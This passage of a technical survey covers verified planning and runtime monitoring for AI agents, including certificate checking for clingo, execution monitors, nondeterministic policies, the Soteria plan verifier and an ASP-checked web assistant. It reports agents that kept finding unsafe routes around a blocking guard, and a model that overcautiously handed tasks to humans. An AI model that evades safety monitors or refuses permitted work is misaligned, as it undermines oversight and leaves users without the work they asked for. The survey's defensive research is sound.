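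LeanPlan can prove that a plan is the cheapest if every action costs 1, but it can't prove that a forbidden state is unreachable. It represents an infinite estimate by a very large number, and its proofs don't cover the states it discards because of such an estimate. A search that finds no plan therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

### Tasks with durations

Some tasks are impossible only because of time limits. Suppose copying a folder takes ten minutes, but the backup drive can stay mounted for at most six. No plan can complete the copy, but the agent could start it at infinitely many moments, so we can't prove this by listing every possible plan.

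Wang and Abdulaziz translate such a task into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast model checker then looks for a way to reach the goal. If there is none, the model checker writes a certificate. A separate program checks the certificate, and others have proved that program correct in Isabelle, so the model checker doesn't have to be trusted.

A certificate for the automata proves something about the planning task only if the automata represent that task correctly. The translation is complicated because it must handle overlapping actions and conditions that hold throughout an action, so Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle that both the translation and the program that performs it are correct. Their proofs closed gaps in earlier informal ones. Their method needs whole numbers within a finite range, and the program that grounds the task remains unverified.

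The idea of combining a fast, untrusted search with a verified translation and a verified checker comes from Abdulaziz and Friedrich Kurz, who presented a verified SAT-based planner in 2023. A SAT formula describes a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, so a verified proof that it is unsatisfiable rules out only plans within that horizon. Proving that no plan exists again requires an argument that the horizon is long enough to include a plan if there is one.

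### Certificates from clingo

Proofs for answer set solvers developed more slowly. ASP-DRUPE, a proof format from 2019, could be used to prove that a program has no answer set. It handled weighted rules only by rewriting them as ordinary ones, and its treatment of optimality proofs was only a sketch. Philipp's format supports both directly, and a modified version of clingo produces the proofs under its default settings.

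The proofs record what the solver learns. For the earlier example of deleting both folders within six steps, where clingo needs four conflicts, the certificate would contain four steps:

1. copy(a) does not occur at step 1.
2. copy(a) does not occur at step 2.
3. copy(a) does not occur at step 3.
4. Contradiction.

To verify step 1 of this certificate, the checker assumes that copy(a) does occur at time step 1 and applies the program's rules until it reaches a contradiction. The certificate lists the rules to use and their order, so the checker doesn't have to search.

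Ordinary propositional reasoning allows circular support, so the login service and the user directory from the earlier example could each be down because of the other. A certificate therefore needs a step that rules out a group of facts when nothing outside the group supports any of them. Philipp proves in Isabelle that such steps are valid.

A certificate of optimality contains the best answer set found and a proof that no answer set has a lower cost. When minimizing the number of actions at horizon 4, for example, the certificate would give an answer set with three actions and derive a contradiction from the assumption that fewer are enough.

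AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote two checkers for this format and proved both correct, one with Isabelle and the other with a tool for the programming language Rust. People reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. Philipp ran clingo on about 3,400 ground programs with 100 combinations of settings. Both checkers accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 proofs from runs that used only options the format supports. With default settings, they accepted 3,521 of 3,530. Writing a proof increased the solving time by about 16%.

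These acceptance rates may be somewhat lower on other programs, because the agents used the same benchmark families to test the format during development. A rejected proof is not dangerous, since the user gets no certified answer. A mistake in the specification would be more serious, because it could affect both checkers. Philipp tested the definition of an answer set on 958 small programs, and its results always agreed with clingo's.

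### Wrong answers from solvers and checkers

While testing these tools, Philipp found that clasp, the part of clingo that searches for answer sets, sometimes gave wrong answers with its default settings. It reported that one program had no answer set when the program had two. In another case, it reported a cost as optimal when a lower one was possible. The error required a choice rule with at least two heads, one of which also appeared in a weighted condition of the same rule.

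The error did not affect programs written in clingo's usual input language, because gringo, which grounds them, rewrites such rules before they reach clasp. The error could affect ground programs written by hand or generated with other tools. The maintainers fixed it within three days of Philipp's report in November 2026.

Proof checkers can be wrong too. A widely used checker for SAT proofs, drat-trim, interpreted the number -010 as -8, because a leading zero marks base 8 in some programming languages, so it accepted a proof that a formula had no solution when it had one. A related checker accepted a contradiction with no supporting steps. Both bugs are good reasons to prove a checker correct rather than just keep it small.

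A correct proof may still be about the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced a valid proof that a set of assumptions was contradictory even though one of them had been withdrawn. Philipp's checkers avoid this by reading the original input themselves, but in ASP that input is the ground program, so they don't check the grounding.

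### Grounding stays trusted

If a bug in gringo dropped every rule for deleting `b`, clingo would report that no plan can delete `b`. Both of Philipp's checkers would accept the certificate, because the claim is true of the faulty ground program. A PDDL validator can reveal a grounding error when clingo returns a plan, but there is no such test when clingo reports that no plan exists.

Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, address this gap for a fragment of first-order logic. Their system, CertiFOX, records each step of grounding, and an independent program checks that the result has the same solutions as the original. Consider the rule "for every folder f, if gone(f), then checked(f)". With the folders a and b, it becomes:

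- if gone(a), then checked(a)
- if gone(b), then checked(b)

If the grounder left out the line for `b`, the checker would reject the result, because the data lists two folders. Checking takes a small multiple of the grounding time. However, CertiFOX doesn't work with ASP programs, and Van Caudenberg and colleagues point out that clingo produces no certificates for its grounding. Extending CertiFOX to ASP would presumably also require preserving the ban on circular support.

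Until such a tool exists, developers can use two easy tests. They can ask clingo for a plan that should exist, such as one that deletes `b` after a check. If clingo finds none, its proof that the agent can't delete `b` unchecked can't be relied on. If the task is in PDDL, they can also compare clingo's answer with Fast Downward's. But if plasp reuses Fast Downward's first phase instead of doing its own translation, a bug in that phase could make both answers wrong.

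## Carrying out a checked plan

An agent can follow a valid plan exactly and still lose data. Suppose it has to clear an old disk with the `wipe` action from the section on PDDL, which requires a checked copy of every folder on the disk. If the disk holds only folder `a`, the plan copy(a), check(a), wipe is valid, and each action's preconditions are true when the agent executes it. But the backup slot is a directory on the same disk, a fact the planning model leaves out, so `wipe` destroys both the folder and its copy.

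This is one of four ways in which carrying out a checked plan can go wrong.

| What happens | In the folder task | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An action has an effect that its description omits | `wipe` also destroys the copy | Comparing the disk with the prediction, though here only after the loss |
| Someone else changes the world | A colleague removes the copy after the check | Reading the disk again just before the deletion |
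| The agent departs from the plan | It calls delete(a) before check(a) | A monitor on every call |
| One step hides many others | An agent told to copy `a` deletes old files to make room | A monitor on the smaller steps as well |

### Checking before and after each action

The usual remedy is to test the plan against the world at every step:

1. Read the facts in the next action's precondition from the disk, not from the agent's own notes. If one is false, go to step 4.
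2. Take the action through the monitor.
3. Read the facts that the action should have changed and those that later steps need. If they match the prediction, return to step 1.
4. If the remaining steps still work, continue. Otherwise repair the plan by adding or moving a few steps, make a new plan from the observed state, or stop and ask someone.

Comparing effects after an action works well if the agent can undo or repeat the action. After `wipe`, the comparison would show that copied(a) has become false, but the data would already be lost. The test before an irreversible action therefore has to cover everything the action might destroy. Here the missing precondition is that the copy is on another disk, which a program can look up in the file system. Even then, someone could move the copy between the test and the action unless the agent locks it first.

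Observations can also differ from predictions because a sensor is wrong. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) points out that systems often respond to any difference by replanning, even when the old plan would still have worked. An agent therefore needs to determine which differences affect the plan.

### Which facts to watch

Causal links, introduced earlier as explanations of a plan, are one way to decide which facts the agent must watch during execution. If check(a) makes checked(a) true for delete(a), the agent must watch checked(a) between these two steps. A change to a fact that no remaining link uses can't invalidate the plan. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) describes a loop that also removes links when the fact they were meant to supply becomes true without the agent's help, for instance because a colleague has already made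 the copy. This can make a planned action unnecessary.

In the folder task, the planning model doesn't protect the copy after it has been checked. The link for copied(a) ends at check(a) because delete(a) requires only checked(a), so a monitor that follows the links won't detect a copy that disappears after the check. No link protects the copy after the deletion either, since the goal is only gone(a). Adding copied(a) to both the precondition of `delete` and the goal closes these gaps.

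Regression, the method that one of the constraint compilers used, gives the complete list of facts to watch. For a set of facts C that must be true after an action x, the facts that must be true before it are

R(C, x) = (C \ add(x)) ∪ pre(x)

provided that x makes nothing in C false. Working backwards from the goal with the improved `delete` gives this table:

| Remaining steps | Facts that must be true now |
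|---|---|
| None | gone(a), copied(a) |
| delete(a) | checked(a), copied(a) |
| check(a), delete(a) | copied(a) |
| copy(a), check(a), delete(a) | free |

The idea goes back to the triangle tables that Fikes and colleagues built for the robot Shakey in 1972. In the version by Fritz and McIlraith, the monitor compares the current state with the rows from the top down and resumes the plan at the first match. Without needing a planner, the agent can start with the check if a colleague has already copied `a`, or copy `a` once more if the copy vanishes after the check and the slot is free again.

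However, this shortcut is dangerous if the agent's records are out of date. Suppose the copy vanishes but checked(a) remains true in the records. Once the agent makes a second copy, the row for delete(a) matches, and the agent deletes the folder without checking the new copy. Losing or replacing a copy must therefore make checked(a) false.

Many plans put steps in an order that doesn't matter, such as handling `a` before `b` when each has its own slot. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) keep only the necessary ordering and compute the conditions for every permitted order at once. On competition domains, their monitor was 2 to 17 times faster than one for a fixed sequence, and up to 2.5 times more robust to unexpected changes.

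*Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) extends the method to PDDL's derived facts. Suppose safe(a) follows from a good copy on either of two disks. If the plan relied on the first disk, the monitor may check only that copy. This check never passes a plan that would fail in the planning model, but it may trigger replanning when the second copy would have been enough. In one domain, the monitor could ignore an average of 73% of the variables over the course of a plan.

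Little and Muise tested the monitor by changing one random variable at a random point and checking whether the plan could resume. On the smallest tasks, the success rate ranged from 0.25% in Sokoban to 72% in a domain about electricity networks. In a maze domain, it fell from 41% on the smallest task to 0.2% on the largest. They conclude that the monitor avoided replanning about half the time, but the rates they report average only 37% for the smallest tasks and 19% for the largest. An agent should therefore have a planner ready for when the plan cannot resume.

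Observation can also be slow. Reading back a terabyte of backups before each deletion may take hours. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) treats whether to observe as a decision problem. Each observation has a cost and may be wrong, and its benefit depends on which alternative plans are still available, so an early warning is worth more if those alternatives will soon disappear. This approach suits decisions about expense and delay, but it is risky for a safety rule unless someone has set a realistic penalty for losing the data.

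### Working out what happened

Before repairing a plan, it helps to know why the prediction failed. An ASP program can look for an explanation with the same rules it uses for planning. Fu, Jauw and Sridharan, in *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback*, do this for a simulated household assistant. The agent records what it did and what it observed, and its planning model includes actions that other people might take. For the folder agent, we can set n to 2, remove the goal constraint and add these lines to the program:

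```
hpd(copy(a),1).  hpd(check(a),2).
obs(copied(a),false,2).

occurs(A,T) :- hpd(A,T).
{ lost(F,T) } :- folder(F), T = 1..n.
ended(copied(F),T) :- lost(F,T).
:- obs(X,false,T), holds(X,T).
#minimize { 1,F,T : lost(F,T) }.
```

Here `hpd` records an action that happened, and `obs` records an observation. Without the choice rule for `lost`, the program has no answer set, because a copy made at step 1 should still exist at step 2. With the rule, the best answer set contains `lost(a,2)`, meaning that someone or something removed the copy during the second step.

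The solver can return only explanations that the program allows. If the copy command had failed silently, the solver would still attribute the problem to a later loss, and the agent might repeat a command that never works. Fu and colleagues also gave their agent full knowledge of the simulated home, so their tests don't show how well diagnosis works when observations are unreliable.

### Planning for several outcomes

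The agent can also prepare for surprises in advance. The optimistic plan described in the section on ASP, also called a weak plan, reaches the goal only if the outcomes are favourable. Other kinds of plan offer stronger guarantees but are harder to compute.

A conformant plan, called a secure plan in the section on ASP, is a fixed sequence of actions that works for every possible starting state and outcome, without any observations. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the backup slot is free, but an action `clear` always empties it. If checks always succeed, the sequence `clear`, `copy(a)`, `check(a)`, `delete(a)` is conformant for the goal `gone(a)`. But `clear` may destroy the only copy of another folder, which the agent could have avoided by looking at the slot first. Conformant planning is therefore a good choice only when the agent can't make observations.

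A contingent plan includes observations and a branch for each result. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* represents such plans in ASP as a sensing action followed by a list of cases. For the folder agent, this might be:

copy(a); check(a); cases(passed → delete(a), failed → alert)

If the agent can always observe the whole state, the planner can instead return a policy, which assigns an action to each state. A strong policy reaches the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions. To find one, we start with the goal states and repeatedly add every state in which some action leads only to states already in the set. If a check can fail, this procedure first adds the states with `checked(a)`, because `delete(a)` always works there. It then stops, because `check(a)` may change nothing in a state where `a` is copied but not checked, so no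 action there is certain to make progress. The starting state never enters the set, which proves that no strong policy exists.

Strong cyclic policies allow trial and error. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) gives the example of a robot that tries to pick up an object until it succeeds. The guarantee depends on fairness, the assumption that if an action occurs infinitely often in the same state, each of its outcomes also occurs infinitely often (Schmalz and Jain, 2026, *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*).

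In the folder task, assuming fairness leads to a bad plan. The planner would return "copy `a`, repeat the check until it passes, then delete `a`". But a damaged copy stays damaged, so a reliable check would fail forever. An unreliable check is worse, because each repetition gives it another chance to pass a damaged copy. The planning model should make a failed check discard the copy, so that the agent has to make a new one. It also makes sense to limit the number of attempts and change the goal to "`a` is deleted or someone has been alerted", because a strong policy then exists that doesn't depend on fairness.

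| Type of plan | Guarantee | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some outcome leads to the goal | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong | Every outcome leads to the goal | EXP-complete |
| Strong cyclic | The goal is reached eventually, given fairness | EXP-complete |
| Conformant | The goal is reached without observations | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent, with partial observation | Every branch leads to the goal | 2-EXP-complete |

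EXPSPACE allows exponential memory and 2-EXP allows doubly exponential time. Conformant planning is hard because the planner has to track the set of states the agent might be in, and seven fluents give 128 states but 2¹²⁸ such sets. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) notes that the complexity drops to PSPACE if the input already lists every state, but for most tasks that list would be far too long. The 2-EXP result for contingent planning comes from Rintanen (2004).

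If no strong policy exists, the agent can still use a best-effort policy, meaning one that no other policy matches against every possible behaviour of the environment and beats against some. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) computes such a policy by following a strong policy where possible and a weak one elsewhere. The planner saves memory by storing only the smallest sets of facts that guarantee success. In our example, {gone(a)} and {checked(a)} together cover 96 of the 128 states. On benchmarks from earlier planners, FONDANT solved at least as many tasks in every domain. It was slower on small and medium-sized tasks and faster on large ones.

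When the goal cannot be reached, a best-effort policy is allowed to take any action. An agent that can delete files needs a safer default, such as stopping.

Schmalz and Jain address this by asking whether an agent can avoid forbidden states, with or without reaching a goal. A state is safe if some policy starting there never enters a forbidden state, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A fault is an action that may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Suppose the only other copy of `a` is on a disk that a colleague might wipe at any moment. Deleting `a` is the fault, even though the data is lost only when the colleague wipes the disk.

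A program can find all unsafe states by starting from the forbidden ones and working backwards, adding each state in which every action may lead to an unsafe one. This takes time linear in the size of the full state graph, which can be exponentially larger than the task description. Schmalz and Jain therefore present an algorithm that starts with a given policy and changes it only where it is unsafe. This suits testing learned policies, because most of their choices may already be safe.

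### Steps that hide other steps

A PDDL action such as copy(a) may stand for a whole job that a language model works out how to do. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement with a travel planner. Fast Downward decides which flights, hotels and taxis to book and in what order, and an agent based on the language model Gemma4-31B makes each booking. The agent also knows the budget, which the PDDL files omit, so it may book a different hotel from the one in the plan.

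They divide the failures by how the system should recover:

| Failure | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The agent books nothing | Try again |
| The agent books something other than planned | Add the actual booking to the PDDL state and plan the rest again |
| The bookings clash, such as a taxi that arrives at the wrong time | Remove the latest booking and plan again |

It is sensible to accept an unplanned hotel booking as the new starting point, but doing the same with an unplanned deletion would only record the damage. For actions like deletion, the monitor has to see the individual commands inside the step. The system also relies on a language model to update the PDDL state after each booking, so an error there would give the planner an incorrect record of what has happened. Daneshi and colleagues present the travel planner as a demonstration and report no success rates.

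This situation mixes two kinds of uncertainty, so ordinary nondeterministic planning doesn't fully describe it. The agent can't control whether a website fails, but it chooses which hotel to book, and a good choice depends on later steps. Daneshi and colleagues therefore give the agent the plan's causal links, so it can see what later bookings need.

### Soteria

A monitor that only blocks actions can leave an agent stuck. The review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study in which a guard blocked 94% of customer-service agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than one in twenty tasks correctly and without breaking a rule, because they kept finding other unsafe routes. The finding comes from a single study, but the difficulty is real because blocking a wrong action gives the agent no information about the right one.

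He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a monitor with a plan that a program has verified in advance. Soteria uses neither PDDL nor ASP. A language model writes the plan as a kind of flowchart, in which each step calls at most one tool and each branch depends on earlier results. The rules are logical formulas about the sequence of calls. For the folder agent, one rule would be:

for every call delete(f), there is an earlier call check(f) that returned "passed"

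A language model drafts the rules from the written policy, and people then correct them and fill gaps. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total.

Before any tool runs, the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, the plan cancels an airline booking made within the last 24 hours but doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown part of the journey. Dafny rejects the plan, and the language model gets up to eight attempts to repair it. If every attempt fails, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor.

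During execution, the language model receives the rest of the flowchart but may call tools that are not in it. The monitor adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls and blocks the new call if the extended record breaks a rule. The agent can then use the plan to find a permitted way forward. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan.

Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can't confirm that such a rule is met when the first action occurs, and the same is true of PDDL's sometime-after constraints. Dafny can verify that every path through the plan includes the later action. If the agent departs from the plan, Soteria can still check for unmet obligations at the end.

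He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and general computer work, the last from the Toolathlon benchmark. No Soteria run broke a rule with any of the four language models, while the baselines completed at most 93% of runs without a violation. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, first for the best baseline and then for Soteria.

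| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 47 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest was for Opus in retail, partly because Opus was too cautious without Soteria. It often gathered all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human. When it had a plan that named the next action, it completed the task.

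He and colleagues measured conformance with the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The perfect conformance score therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules capture the policy. For example, one rule is meant to set compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula printed in the paper allows either amount in either case. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still count as fully conformant.

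How much plan verification contributes is also uncertain. In the airline tasks, adding verification to an unverified plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate only from 44% to 46% and left Gemini's at 32%. Adding reusable, separately verified parts raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini five times with only three repair attempts per plan. Soteria then averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, which monitors calls without a verified plan, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria had a clearer advantage in conformance, at 100% compared with 91.2%.

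Soteria also does not entirely remove the conflict between safety and usefulness, contrary to what He and colleagues suggest. In Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guard if we ignore violations, but only 18.6% with Soteria. Many of the unguarded completions broke a rule, so the lower completion rate may be acceptable. Planning also made the airline and retail tasks cost about two to seven times as much as with the same language model unguarded, because Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and most became cheaper.

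For the folder agent, the main gap would be that Soteria's rules apply to the record of the agent's own calls. If a colleague removes the copy after `check(a)` has passed, the record still contains a successful check, and the monitor allows the deletion. To close this gap, `delete` itself should confirm that the copy exists and matches the original, and delete nothing otherwise.

### A web assistant with an ASP check

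*Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP* (Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues, presented in June 2026) describes a system that checks the agent's intended actions rather than a full plan. A language model translates the user's request into logical facts, and an ASP solver tests them before anything changes on the web page.

In one example, someone asks an online shop for blue cashmere coats under €1500 for a business meeting. The language model should produce facts for the category, colour, material and price. It might also infer that the user wants suits. The shop has a suits category, but the word "suits" doesn't appear in the request. A constraint requires the words of such a filter to come from the request, so the program has no answer set and the assistant stops.

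This test for invented details takes little computation, but it compares words rather than meanings. For the request "any colour except blue", it would pass a filter that selects blue coats, because the word "blue" appears in the request.

The solver also doesn't check the sequence of clicks and form entries, which a planner chooses after the facts have passed. Two simpler rules limit the assistant at this stage. It may use only the controls that the page's author has marked, and it may never press a button that submits a form. It can open the filter panel and fill in the fields, but the user has to click "Apply". A folder agent built this way would select `a`, show the result of the check and leave the delete button to a person.

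| | Soteria | Web assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Checked in advance | Every path through the plan | The facts extracted from the request |
| Checked during execution | Every tool call | Whether the page's author allowed the control |
| Irreversible actions | Allowed if they obey the rules | Left to the user |
| Evaluation | 207 tasks | None yet |

Leaving the last click to the user is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on a complete set of rules. It works less well if the agent has hundreds of deletions to make, since people tend to approve long lists without reading them.

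### Two experiences from space flight

In 2001 Monica Nogueira, Marcello Balduccini, Michael Gelfond and colleagues described an early ASP application that also left the decision to people, a decision-support system for Space Shuttle flight controllers. It covered the small jets that steer the shuttle in orbit, along with their tanks, valves and switches. Controllers had procedures for likely failures, but there were far too many combinations to prepare for each one. Given the parts that had failed, the program could search for switch settings that still brought fuel to the jets needed for a manoeuvre. It could also check a plan that a controller proposed.

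NASA's Remote Agent, a planning and execution system that used neither PDDL nor ASP, controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and colleagues had examined part of its execution software with the model checker SPIN and found five errors in how simultaneous processes interacted. During the flight, the Remote Agent stalled because of a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. Engineers on the ground found the cause, and the experiment later resumed and met its goals.

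The deadlock was in a neighbouring part of the software that the earlier verification had not covered, and the error had the same form as one of the five that Havelund and colleagues had already found. Checking the plan could not have revealed it, because the fault was in the program that executed the plan.
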